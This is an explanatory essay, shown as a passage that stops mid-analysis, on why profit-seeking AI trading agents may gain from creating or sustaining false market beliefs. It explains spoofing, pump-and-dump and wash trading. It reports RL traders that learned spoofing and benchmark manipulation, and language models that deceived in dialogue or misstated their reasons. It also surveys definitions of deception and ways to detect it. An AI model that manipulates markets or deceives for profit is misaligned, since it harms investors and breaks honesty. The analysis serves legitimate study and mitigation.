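# Profit-seeking AI agents and the incentive to create or sustain false public beliefs

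## Background: prices, beliefs and AI agents that trade

A profit-seeking AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over time and that its developers or users have trained or instructed to increase financial return. The clearest examples are trading programs, which buy and sell shares, currencies or other assets and are judged by their account balance. Prices depend on what people believe, so such an agent can profit by learning something true before other traders do, or when other traders are mistaken. It can also cause those mistakes, for example by posting a false rumour about a company whose shares it owns, or by placing a large order that it plans to cancel. Human traders have long done both, and most countries forbid it as market manipulation. For AI agents, it is a separate question whether the incentive to mislead exists, whether an agent discovers and acts on it, and how much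 harm results.

### Price and fundamental value

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, usually through a regular payment called a dividend. Its fundamental value is what it is worth given the facts, whatever its current price. In the simplest model, the company pays the same yearly dividend D forever, the interest rate stays at r, and the value is D / r. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, ran AI traders in a simulated stock market, and one of them used this formula to value a share with an expected dividend of $1.40 at an interest rate of 5% as 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. Since $28 in a bank at 5% also earns $1.40 a year, nobody has reason to pay more than that for the share, leaving risk aside.

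Real companies change their dividends, and nobody knows what future dividends will be. Each trader makes an estimate, and the market price results from these estimates. On an exchange, traders place orders to buy at or below a chosen price or to sell at or above one, and a trade happens when a buy order and a sell order match. Suppose five traders each own one share and have enough cash to buy another, and they value a share at $24, $26, $28, $30 and $32. More of them want to buy than sell at prices below $28, and more want to sell than buy at prices above it, so the price settles at $28.

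Now a rumour spreads that the dividend will rise to $1.60, which would make the share worth $32. If the two most pessimistic traders believe it, the price settles at $32, though nothing about the company has changed. If only the two most optimistic traders believe it, the price stays at $28, because they were already buying. In real markets, traders with more money have more influence on the price, and an optimist can borrow to buy extra shares. But the price still reflects what traders believe, weighted by what they can spend, so a false belief moves it as far as a true one backed by the same amount of money.

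Price can also differ from value because traders try to predict what other traders will do. The AI trader in Lopez-Lira's market valued the share at $28 when it was trading at $29, but it expected the price to stay near $29 and offered 1,000 shares for sale at $29.50. It explained the order by saying the price might rise, which doesn't fit well with its forecast. People do much the same. Lopez-Lira cites one laboratory study in which even finance professionals were prone to bubbles, where prices run far above value, and another that traced bubbles largely to confusion about what the fundamental value was.

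### Long and short positions

A trader's position is what the trader owns or owes in an asset. A long position gains when the price rises. Someone who buys 100 shares at $28 pays $2,800. If the price rises to $32, she can sell for $3,200, a $400 gain. If it falls to $24, she has lost $400. The most she can lose is the $2,800 she paid.

A short position gains when the price falls. The trader borrows 100 shares, sells them at $28 for $2,800, and owes the lender 100 shares. If the price drops to $24, he buys them back for $2,400, returns them, and keeps $400 less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $32, he loses $400, and his possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

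Both traders' profits depend on the difference between the prices at which they opened and closed their positions, not on fundamental value. The designer of an experiment can make fundamental value matter. In Lopez-Lira's simulator, when the agents know which round is the last, any shares they still hold at the end pay out at fundamental value. When the market has no announced end, the simulator scores the agents at the last market price, so an agent with a long position does better if that price is too high, whatever the cause.

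### How manipulators mislead a market

Information-based manipulation moves a price by spreading false or misleading statements. Its best-known form is the pump and dump, in which the manipulator buys an asset, raises its price with false claims, and sells to the people who believed them. With the share above, the manipulator would buy at $28, start the rumour about the $1.60 dividend, and sell at $32. When the company pays its usual $1.40, the price falls back and the late buyers bear the loss. Short and distort reverses the scheme. The manipulator takes a short position, spreads false bad news, such as a dividend cut to $1.20, and buys the shares back at about $24.

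Trade-based manipulation moves a price without any statement, through orders or trades meant to give a false impression. It works because traders watch one another's orders for signs of what other people know. In spoofing, the manipulator places orders that he intends to cancel. Suppose he wants to sell 500 shares and the price is $28.00. He enters orders to buy 20,000 shares at $27.95. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids to $28.10, so he sells them his 500 shares and cancels the large orders. He gains ten cents a share, or $50, and can do it again a minute later. He risks somebody selling to him before he cancels, which would leave him with 20,000 shares he never wanted.

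In wash trading, one person is both buyer and seller, usually through two accounts. Ownership of the shares does not change and the manipulator pays only fees, but the exchange reports a sale. Outsiders see a busy market, perhaps with a rising price, and some mistake the activity for real interest and buy.

Manipulators can combine these methods, for instance by wash trading a share to lend colour to a rumour about it. It is still worth keeping statements and orders apart, for two reasons. Anyone can check a statement against the facts, whereas a buy order is neither true nor false, and what makes it a spoof is the plan to cancel it. The methods also call for different equipment. An agent that can do nothing except enter orders can spoof, but it cannot start a rumour. (Cornering a market, which means buying up so much of an asset that one can dictate its price, also counts as manipulation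 in law. It needs nobody to be mistaken about anything.)

### Two kinds of trading agent

The experiments on AI traders use two sorts of system, and they come to manipulation, if they come to it, by very different routes.

A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a state, a set of numbers describing, for example, recent prices, the orders waiting on the exchange, and its own cash and shares. It then picks an action, such as buying, selling, or entering or cancelling an order, and receives a reward, typically the change in the value of its account. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which starts out more or less random. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely.

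One simple method keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each state. After every trial the estimate moves part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where α is a small number such as 0.1. (Full versions also add in the rewards the agent can expect later on.) Take an agent with 500 shares to sell and two actions to choose from. It can sell at once, which earns nothing beyond the going price. Or it can enter a huge buy order, sell, and cancel, which earns the extra $50 of the spoofing example. The estimate for the longer sequence starts at 0, rises to $5 after one trial and $9.50 after two, and keeps moving towards $50. Before long the policy favours it.

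Nothing in that calculation represents another trader's beliefs. The agent has no concept of a buyer, demand or a lie, and its designer need not have thought about them either. It has a table of numbers, or a neural network that serves the same purpose, in which a certain sequence of actions scores well. A reinforcement-learning trader can therefore produce the same pattern of orders as a spoofer without understanding what the orders mean to the people who see them. It will do so only if the sequence is among its available actions, it happens to try the sequence during training, and other traders react to the waiting orders. In a simulator where other traders ignore those orders, placing them earns nothing, so the agent has no reward from which to learn the sequence.

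A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing and then trained further to follow instructions. A developer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a trading account, email or social media. The software around the model sends it an instruction, the latest market data and a list of the tools. The model writes a reply, which may name a tool and the settings for it, such as an order to sell 1,000 shares at no less than $29.50. The software carries out the order, adds the result to the text that the model will read next, and runs the model again.

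Such an agent gets its goal in plain words. Lopez-Lira's speculator was told in one sentence to try to profit from market inefficiencies, while other agents in the same market were told to act as value investors or as market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell. The agents kept to these roles even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models follow instructions and do not maximise profit by default. On this finding, the profit motive comes from the prompt, where a user can include it or leave it out. However, the finding is about models from 2024 and early 2025. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, reports that developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards. In an agent trained that way, some of the push towards profit comes from the training and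 does not appear in the prompt.

A language model can describe in words how a rumour would affect a share price and who would fall for it, which a table of numbers cannot do. It is much less certain that the reasons it writes down are what actually cause its actions. Ren and colleagues cite studies in which agents misstated in writing why they had acted, and others in which the same inputs did not reliably produce the same decision. These agents also carry notes from one session to the next. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a falsified headline about an upgrade for the chip company NVIDIA, stores the belief that the outlook is positive, and buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. Trading agents' beliefs, which can be false, now help set prices alongside those of other traders.

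### AI agents in real markets, late 2026

According to Ren and colleagues, language-model agents now read market data, write investment arguments, decide how much to stake and place the orders, and some do so with real money. Agents also trade against one another in public contests. The most visible growth has been among brokers that serve small investors, nearly all of it since the spring of 2026.

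Robinhood (2026), an American broker, announced on 27 May that customers could connect AI agents of their choice to a separate account, where the agents could trade shares with money the customer had deposited. The customer gets a notice of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. In the small print, Robinhood stated that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the first agents at the rival broker Public to 31 March, those at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to 11 June and those at SoFi to late June. It also describes a letter in which seven members of Congress asked the US securities regulator how it planned to police such trading. In Europe, on 25 August, Scalable Capital became the first bank to let customers trade real money through outside AI assistants, according to PYMNTS's *Retail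 Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026).

Over the same months, some brokers made human approval of each trade optional. When Interactive Brokers (2026) connected its accounts to Anthropic's model Claude on 1 June, clients approved every trade. By 21 October, according to a further release (Interactive Brokers, 2026), the company offered clients an AI that watches more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and submits trades by criteria they set. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, confirms that clients don't need to approve these orders individually. Robinhood put agents inside its own app at the end of September. Customers approve each order unless they switch approvals off, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). Charles Schwab has been more cautious. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader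 AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which the model may not move client funds.

AI agents still trade with small sums. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that about 29 million Robinhood customers can now use the agents, and that just over 150,000, or about one in two hundred, had opened agent accounts before the September launch. In late October Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript of the call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers had on the platform. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Across 150,000 accounts that would be 200 trades per account per day, so the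 figure probably includes price requests and other traffic as well as completed trades.

Divided among the accounts counted in September, $250 million is roughly $1,700 each. Orders of that size will not move the share price of a large company, though they might move that of a tiny one, and thousands of agents placing the same order at once could have a larger effect. The effect of a rumour, by contrast, depends on how much money its readers have.

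Whether these agents can publish a false claim depends on what else their owners have connected. Robinhood's May service covers trades and card purchases and has no function for posting. But customers may bring an agent "from anywhere", and a language-model agent can be given a social media account as another tool. Robinhood's figures cover accounts, dollars and transactions, but not how many of the connected agents can also post. On the same day as the trading service, the company announced a virtual credit card for agents and suggested a website domain as one possible purchase.

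## When profit depends on other people being wrong

A trader who owns a share can make money by changing what other people think of it. The amount depends on the trader's position, how much the price moves when beliefs change, and the cost and risk of the attempt.

### The profit formula

Let x be an agent's position in shares, positive when it is long and negative when it is short, and let p0 be the price at which it opened the position. The market price p depends on public belief b, which could be the dividend that traders expect on average. If the agent publishes a message and then closes its position, its expected profit is

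profit = x(p(b) − p0) − c − qF

Here c is the cost of producing and spreading the message, q is the chance that somebody catches the agent, and F is the penalty it then faces, including any profit it has to hand back.

A small rise in belief earns the agent x · p′(b) per unit of belief, where p′(b) is the amount the price rises for each unit that belief rises. For example, if a share's price is its expected yearly dividend divided by an interest rate of 5%, each extra cent of expected dividend adds 20 cents to the price. An owner of 10,000 shares then gains $2,000, whether or not the company will actually pay the extra cent.

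An agent's incentive to lie depends on what it could earn by telling the truth or saying nothing. Suppose it has bought 10,000 shares at $10 in a company that pays an annual dividend of 50 cents a share. If the agent has lawfully worked out that the directors are about to raise the dividend, it can publish the truth, wait for the price to rise and sell, without risking a penalty. If the dividend will stay at 50 cents, the truth will leave the price at $10 and only a falsehood will raise it. Lying is more profitable when it moves the price further in the agent's favour than truth or silence would, by enough to cover the extra cost and risk.

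Say the agent starts a rumour that the dividend will rise to 55 cents, and the price jumps to $11. The agent's own selling pushes the price back down, so it gets an average of $10.70 a share, a gain of $7,000. If the chance of detection is 5% and we ignore c, the expected penalty is 0.05 × F, so F must be $140,000 to cancel the expected gain. At a 1% chance of detection, F must be $700,000. If the authorities only took back the $7,000 from the traders they caught, the expected penalty at a 5% chance of detection would be $350.

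A human trader may fear a $140,000 loss more than this arithmetic suggests, because it could end their career. A reinforcement-learning trader that maximises average reward treats a 5% chance of losing $140,000 the same as a certain loss of $7,000, provided the penalty is part of its reward. Regulators fine the owner, often long after the trade. Unless the designer builds such fines into the agent's training or instructions, the agent acts as if F were zero, even when the fine would ruin the owner.

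The harm can also be much larger than the agent's gain. If the price returns to $10, the people who bought those 10,000 shares have lost $7,000 in total. But other owners also sold shares at the raised price, perhaps a hundred times as many, and their buyers lost money too.

### How the incentive changes with the position

The same false message can be worth $7,000 to one agent and nothing to another. The table assumes the message moves the price of a $10 share by 70 cents, and it leaves out c and qF.

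| Position when the message goes out | Error that pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no plan to trade | None | No gain |
| Long 10,000 shares, bought at $10 | Price too high | Sells at $10.70, gains $7,000 |
| Short 10,000 shares, sold at $10 | Price too low | Buys back at $9.30, gains $7,000 |
| None yet, but plans to buy 10,000 shares | Price too low now, correct later | Buys at $9.30, sells at $10, gains $7,000 |

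If the agent has no position, the formula reduces to −c − qF, so speaking can only lose money. But an agent that can trade can take a position before it speaks. The planned buyer in the last row gains from a false belief until it buys and from the truth afterwards, so it may start a rumour, buy, and publish an accurate correction on the same day.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for incentives of this kind, using a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it influences. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a quantity, meaning a reason to influence it as a tool, only if the arrows lead from the agent's decision through that quantity to its reward. The paper's example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which change the clicks, so the program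 can gain by changing opinions. For a trader, the path runs from message to public belief to price to profit, and closing the position removes the arrow from price to profit.

The test shows where an incentive is possible, but as Everitt and colleagues point out, it cannot compare the strength of two incentives. That comparison requires numbers such as x and p′(b). They also suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains no reward by changing the user. A trading firm could do something similar by scoring its agent on an estimate of value that the agent's messages cannot affect.

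However, if an agent cannot profit from influencing people, it also has no financial reason to inform them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a small game in which one agent sees a hidden number and sends a report to another, which bets on the number. The reporter usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The bettor still does best by following the reports. When the researchers removed the reporter's influence over the bettor from its training, the reporter learned nothing, because influence was its only way to earn.

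### Four ways to profit from an error

Suppose a share worth $10 trades at $11 because of a false rumour. An agent that has studied the accounts can sell it short and wait for the price to fall. The agent exploits an existing error without changing anyone's mind, and its sale pushes the price slightly towards $10. Much ordinary investment research aims to find and profit from such errors.

Creating an error means starting the rumour. The agent's message, or its misleading orders, change b from what it would otherwise have been. Sustaining an error means keeping b wrong for longer, for instance by repeating somebody else's rumour or by attacking an accurate correction. Silence can have a similar effect when the agent knows the truth and others would listen. It costs nothing and rarely brings a penalty, so c and qF are close to zero. (A trader who rides a bubble, buying an overpriced asset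 to sell it before the fall, is exploiting the error and also supporting it a little, since each purchase helps to hold the price up.)

Altering the record that settles a bet is different, because it may not involve public belief. A bet on rainfall pays according to what a particular gauge recorded, so someone who pours water into the gauge collects even if the whole town knows the day was dry. In the formula, the payout depends on the record instead of p(b). Many financial contracts similarly settle on a benchmark, a published figure calculated from trades. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded only for profit, learned to manipulate a benchmark.

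Their report also explains more generally why agents come to have reasons to deceive, starting with information asymmetry, where one party knows something that bears on a deal and the other does not. The seller of a used car, for example, knows its faults. That knowledge is worth money, so a selfish seller has reason to guard it and, where the seller's interests differ from the buyer's, to make the car look better than it is. Honest sellers suffer too, because the buyer cannot take anyone's word, so a good car may go unsold or the two must pay for an inspection. Hammond and colleagues expect the same between AI agents that act for different people, and suggest that an agent running on a larger model may find it easier to deceive one on a smaller model. They do not expect smarter agents to solve bargaining failures by default, because such failures come from the parties' interests and not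 from a lack of skill. For the same reason, it seems that smarter agents would not by default stop making misleading claims about what they sell.

Hammond and colleagues also cite a well-known argument on the other side. If the seller of the best car can prove its condition, he will. Buyers then assume that any car without proof is worse, which gives the seller of the next-best car a reason to prove its condition too, and so on until buyers take a lack of proof as a sign of a bad car. The argument applies only to claims that people can check, such as a dividend that a company has already announced, and not to a rumour about next month's board meeting.

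### What counts as deception

A hypothetical reinforcement-learning trader has one action besides trading, which is to post "the dividend will rise" on social media. During training it learns to buy, post and then sell, which earns $7,000. It posts the message regardless of what the company has decided. It has no data on dividends and no representation of its readers. Is it deceiving them?

The posting trader is deceiving people under the dictionary definition, which is to cause someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers find that definition too broad. It would count a white object under red light as deceiving people, and also a woman who gives someone the wrong date for a talk because she misremembers it. The traditional definition therefore adds that the deceiver must cause the belief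 intentionally, and must know or believe that it is false. The trader has no view about the dividend, so it is not deceiving anyone in this sense. The philosopher Thomas Carson relaxes the second condition, requiring only that the deceiver does not believe the claim. In one of his examples, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. Like Michael, the trader has no view on whether its claim is true. But Carson still requires intention, and it is not obvious that a program with no concept of a reader can intend to do anything to one.

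Ward and co-authors proposed a definition in 2023 that tries to settle this by behaviour alone. Sahbane and colleagues restate it. It belongs to the theory of causal games, which are diagrams of what each player can observe and influence. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim when three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

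Here, someone believes a claim if they act as though they had observed it to be true, and would act differently if they observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be content to do something else if that outcome were certain to happen anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses to defend or retreat, and T sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. S's best policy is always to defend. T then does best not to attack a defender, since the defender is strong nine times in ten.

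A weak S gets 2 points if it defends. If it retreated, T would attack and S would get 1. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3. So a weak S defends in order to prevent the attack, and the first condition holds. T has a false belief, because it acts as though S were strong but would have attacked if it had known S was weak. S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not respond to the claim that it is strong, and by this definition S does not believe that claim.

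The posting trader meets the same conditions for deception, even though it has no idea that its readers exist. Some readers buy because of the post but would not have bought if they had seen the real dividend plans, so they have a false belief. The trader posts the message whether or not it is true, so it does not believe the message. To test for intention, one could retrain the trader in a simulator where those readers buy whether or not it posts, and each post costs a cent. If it then stops posting, it had been posting to cause the purchases.

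*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the test for intention further and uses it to separate means from side effects. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not light the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway, but he still would if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he intended the payment and not the damage to the car. The paper also proves that an agent can intend an outcome, in this sense, under the same condition on the diagram that Everitt and colleagues found for instrumental control incentives. This ties deception closely to the profit formula, because an agent that misleads people for the sake of x · p′(b) is using their belief as a means. However, the behavioural test matches what goes on inside an agent only if the agent would find the best policy under any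 change to its surroundings and adapts only in order to gain, and real trading agents may meet neither condition.

Other writers leave intention out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) omits it because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models, and takes its approach from the study of animal signals. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits the sender. This definition does not clearly settle whether the posting trader deceives, because the trader has no belief to compare with the receiver's. It also implies, strangely, that a sender who is wrong about the facts can deceive someone into believing the truth.

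*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception only by its effect, as the distance between a listener's beliefs and the facts after hearing the speaker. This measure agreed with human judgments of deception better than the existing measures the paper tested. It would classify the trader who posts as deceptive, but also an honest analyst whose forecast turned out to be wrong.

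At the other extreme, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) holds that an agent with no beliefs "can't really mislead". This position is closer to Ward's than it looks, because the paper allows beliefs to be attributed to a system based on how it functions. Much of the disagreement is over the word "belief". For markets, a workable definition of deception is causing someone else to hold a false belief as a means to one's own end. This covers the trader who posts but not the unlucky analyst.

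Silence is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count letting someone keep a false belief as deception. Narrower definitions, such as Carson's, require the deceiver to cause the false belief or cause it to persist. An agent that says nothing while selling overpriced shares profits from the buyers' error either way. Chisholm and Feehan would say it has deceived the buyers, but under the narrower definitions it has done so only if its silence counts as a cause of their error.

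### The argument that profit leads to deception

The case for expecting a profit-seeking AI agent to mislead people rests on five premises:

1. Other people's errors can increase the agent's profit.
2. The agent can affect what they believe.
3. The gain from misleading them exceeds the expected cost.
4. The agent discovers this.
5. Nothing in its goals or limits outweighs the gain.

If the first three premises are true, the incentive exists. Whether the agent acts on it depends on the last two. Each premise faces a serious objection.

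Many traders make their money by spreading the truth. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011 in which small investors took short positions and then published what they had found about the company. Shareholders looked up the companies' official filings in large numbers and sold, and the prices fell. An earlier version of the paper describes these investors as "profitably correcting overpricing". *Short Selling and the Price Discovery Process* reports that prices on the New York Stock Exchange were more accurate when short sellers were more active. An agent that can choose its position after learning the facts can choose one that will make money when those facts become public.

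This refutes any claim that profit-seekers must deceive. It is weaker evidence against the premise that profit depends on other people being wrong, because these short sellers also needed an error to exist, even though they profited by ending it. Such errors are limited in number and expensive to find, whereas anyone can invent a rumour about any company. A short seller also still has an incentive to push the price down after it reaches the shares' true value. Suppose an agent is short 10,000 shares at $11 when they are worth $10. An accurate report that brings the price to $10 earns the agent $10,000. An exaggerated report that brings it to $9.50 earns $15,000, and the extra $5,000 comes from a new error, since investors now undervalue the shares.

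In *Rumors*, Van Bommel (2003) uses a mathematical model to show that an investor can profit from other people's mistakes without lying to them. An informed investor with little money passes a vague but informative tip to followers. They trade on it and sometimes push the price too far. The investor can tell when this has happened and then trades the other way. The followers profit too, at the expense of people who were trading without information. Honest trading can also be profitable while adding little of value for others, as when someone trades just ahead of news that is about to come out anyway (*The Market Is the Reward*, 2026).

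One agent's power to change public belief is easy to overestimate. Most of the agents now connected to retail brokers control small accounts, and an audience that knows a speaker has money at stake will discount what it hears. But an agent can also influence belief just by placing orders, and some of its audience may be other programs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which misleading commentary shared among language-model traders led them to trade against fundamental value. The experimenters supplied that commentary, so the result is evidence that such traders are easy to mislead, but not evidence of whether one would try to mislead others.

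The objection about cost is that agents can be deterred from deception. A $140,000 penalty cancels the gain in the example above, and an agent whose owner wants to stay in business also risks losing all its later profits. But the other terms in the formula are changing. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), generative models have made plausible misinformation cheap to produce in bulk, which lowers c. The effect on q is harder to judge, because investigators can use the same models. The premise that deception pays will be true of some trades and false of others, so there is little point in asking whether it holds in general.

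An incentive to deceive has no effect on an agent that never discovers deception is profitable, and Lopez-Lira's traders kept to their assigned roles even when that lost them money. But simple learners do sometimes discover it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning trader, rewarded only for profit, that discovered spoofing in simulation once it could place and cancel orders. A language model doesn't need to discover such tactics by trial and error, since its training text is full of accounts of market fraud. This makes it harder for researchers to tell why a model produced a falsehood, because it may have done so by imitation or by chance rather than for profit.

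In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes a way to tell these apart. A tester asks a model that has traded on inside information whether it did so. A false denial would protect its gains. The tester then asks the same question of a model that made no such trade and would gain nothing from a false confession. If the model favours the falsehood only where it benefits, the advantage is probably part of the cause. One could test a rumour-spreading agent similarly, by checking whether it spreads false good news when it is long and false bad news when it is short. In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour with no such mechanism behind it, and other cases in which the listener's knowledge changed the model's preference for misleading. Even then, he argues, the goal may have come from the prompt or the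 training data. This matters for predicting when the behaviour will appear, but it does not change how much a person who bought the overpriced share has lost.

Developers can do most about the last premise. They can train a model to be honest, withhold the tools it would need to deceive, or forbid certain actions. Each of these adds a penalty h to the formula for saying something false, and if h is large enough, no rumour is worth spreading. Chen and colleagues write that capable systems with an incentive "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it, which leaves out h. Evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues suggests that h is often small but that training can raise it. They gave language models conversational tasks, such as persuading a buyer to visit a house, and judged about 26% of the models' turns deceptive even when the instructions seemed harmless. Models that had already been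 trained on human ratings, the usual method for making them safe, still deceived 43% of the time on average. Further training that penalised false beliefs in the listener cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-trained models. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and none of them was trading. Developers who now tune models on trading profit are pushing them towards deception, unless they also penalise misleading people.

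## Why an audience believes a speaker with money at stake

A trader who praises a share he owns has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and his listeners know it. If they ignore him, the price doesn't move and he gains nothing by lying. Ignoring the speaker therefore removes the incentive to deceive when he is a known opportunist who speaks once, but it works badly when some speakers are honest and investors can't tell which, because ignoring everyone also means losing true information.

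### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it affects the speaker's payoff only through what listeners believe. Suppose a trader wants the highest possible price for his shares, whatever the company is worth. If saying "good news" raised the price, he would say it every time, so hearing it would not change a rational listener's estimate of the company's value.

When the speaker's and listener's interests partly coincide, some information gets through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reports only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 cents, and an adviser wants her clients to overestimate it by 10 cents. If they believed exact figures, she would add 10 cents to each one. But she can credibly tell them whether the value is above or below 30 cents. Clients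 who hear "below" guess 15 cents, and clients who hear "above" guess 65. If the true value is exactly 30, she wants them to guess 40, which is 25 cents from either guess. She prefers "below" at any lower value and "above" at any higher value, so she has no reason to misreport.

Such reports can carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer. If this adviser wanted her clients to overestimate by 25 cents or more, they could not believe anything she said. Listeners also can't believe a trader who simply wants a higher price, unless they think he might be honest.

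### Honest speakers and opportunists

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied listeners who repeatedly meet a speaker whose motives they are unsure of. The speaker becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from using that credibility to deceive them. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, applied this idea to company insiders and market gurus, but assumed that speakers have imperfect information, so an honest speaker is sometimes wrong.

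In the model, an asset pays $1 if its state is good and nothing if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. The speaker sees a private signal that is usually right, and announces "good" or "bad". Investors set a new price, the speaker trades, and everyone then sees what the asset pays. The same speaker returns in the next round with a new signal. An honest speaker always reports the signal. An opportunist reports whatever earns the most over time, and can trade in either direction. Investors don't know which type they are hearing, but they have a starting level of trust, which is the probability they give to the speaker being honest. (Credibility usually depends on being informed as well, but in this model every speaker is.)

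It is easiest to see how investors update their beliefs if the opportunist always says "good", like a trader with shares to sell. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses an adviser with this one-way bias. Suppose 70% of speakers are honest, an honest speaker's signal is right 80% of the time, and the asset is good in 500 of 1,000 announcements. Honest speakers make 350 of those 500 announcements and correctly say "good" in 280, while opportunists say "good" in all of their 150, for a total of 430 true claims. In the other 500, honest speakers say "good" by mistake 70 times and opportunists say it 150 times, for a total of 220 false claims.

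So investors who hear "good" should put the probability that it is true at 430 / 650, or about 0.66. If they don't mind risk, they raise the price from 50 to 66 cents. If the claim proves false, the chance that the speaker was honest is 70 / 220, or about 0.32. The table repeats the calculation for signals that are right 99% of the time.

| | Signals right 80% of the time | Signals right 99% of the time |
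|---|---|---|
| Price after "good" | 66 cents | 76 cents |
| Trust if the claim proves true | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Trust if the claim proves false | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Price if the speaker says "good" again after a false claim | 56 cents | 51 cents |

These investors know that three in ten speakers are opportunists, but paying 66 cents is still rational. The asset is worth 80 cents on average when an honest speaker recommends it and 50 cents when an opportunist does. The buyers gain 14 cents a share from honest speakers, lose 16 from opportunists, and break even overall. Opportunists can profit only because some speakers are honest. Because investors can't tell the two apart, an honest speaker's good news raises the price to only 66 cents instead of 80.

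### How noise protects a liar

If a speaker's private information were perfect, one false claim would reduce trust in him to zero, and nothing he said later could restore it. If the information is 99% accurate, a false claim still almost proves dishonesty, because honest speakers make hardly any. At 80% accuracy, honest mistakes account for nearly a third of false claims, so an opportunist keeps enough trust after a false claim to move the price again. Benabou and Laroque write that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", because investors can never be certain that they lied.

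Noise also makes honest speakers less informative, however, so each lie moves the price less and lying isn't necessarily more profitable. In the example, three false claims in a row raise the price by about 16, 6 and 1 cents when signals are 80% accurate, a total of 23 cents. When signals are 99% accurate, the first lie alone raises it by 26 cents. Noise mainly helps an opportunist who wants to keep an audience for years or who fears prosecution.

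Benabou and Laroque argue that honest mistakes make fraud very hard to prove conclusively. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, replies that investigators often have other evidence about whether a false statement was deliberate. For example, a message in which the speaker admits the plan would settle the question, no matter how noisy his information was.

### Why an opportunist sometimes tells the truth

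In Benabou and Laroque's full model, the opportunist can profit from lies in both directions and decides each time whether a lie is worth the loss of trust. Let λ be the investors' trust, a the accuracy of the signal, and t the chance that an opportunist reports truthfully. After "good", the price in dollars is

π = λa + (1 − λ)[ta + (1 − t)(1 − a)]

and after "bad" it is 1 − π. The first term covers honest speakers. The second covers opportunists, who are right if they report a correct signal or reverse a mistaken one. Once the asset has paid out, trust becomes λa / π if the announcement was right and λ(1 − a) / (1 − π) if it was wrong.

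Take λ = 0.7 and a = 0.8 again, and suppose investors expect every opportunist to lie (t = 0). The price is then 62 cents after "good" and 38 cents after "bad". An opportunist whose signal is good expects the asset to pay 80 cents on average. If he tells the truth, he buys at 62 cents and expects to gain 18 cents. If he says "bad", he buys at 38 cents and expects to gain 42 cents. He therefore expects to gain 24 cents more in this round by lying.

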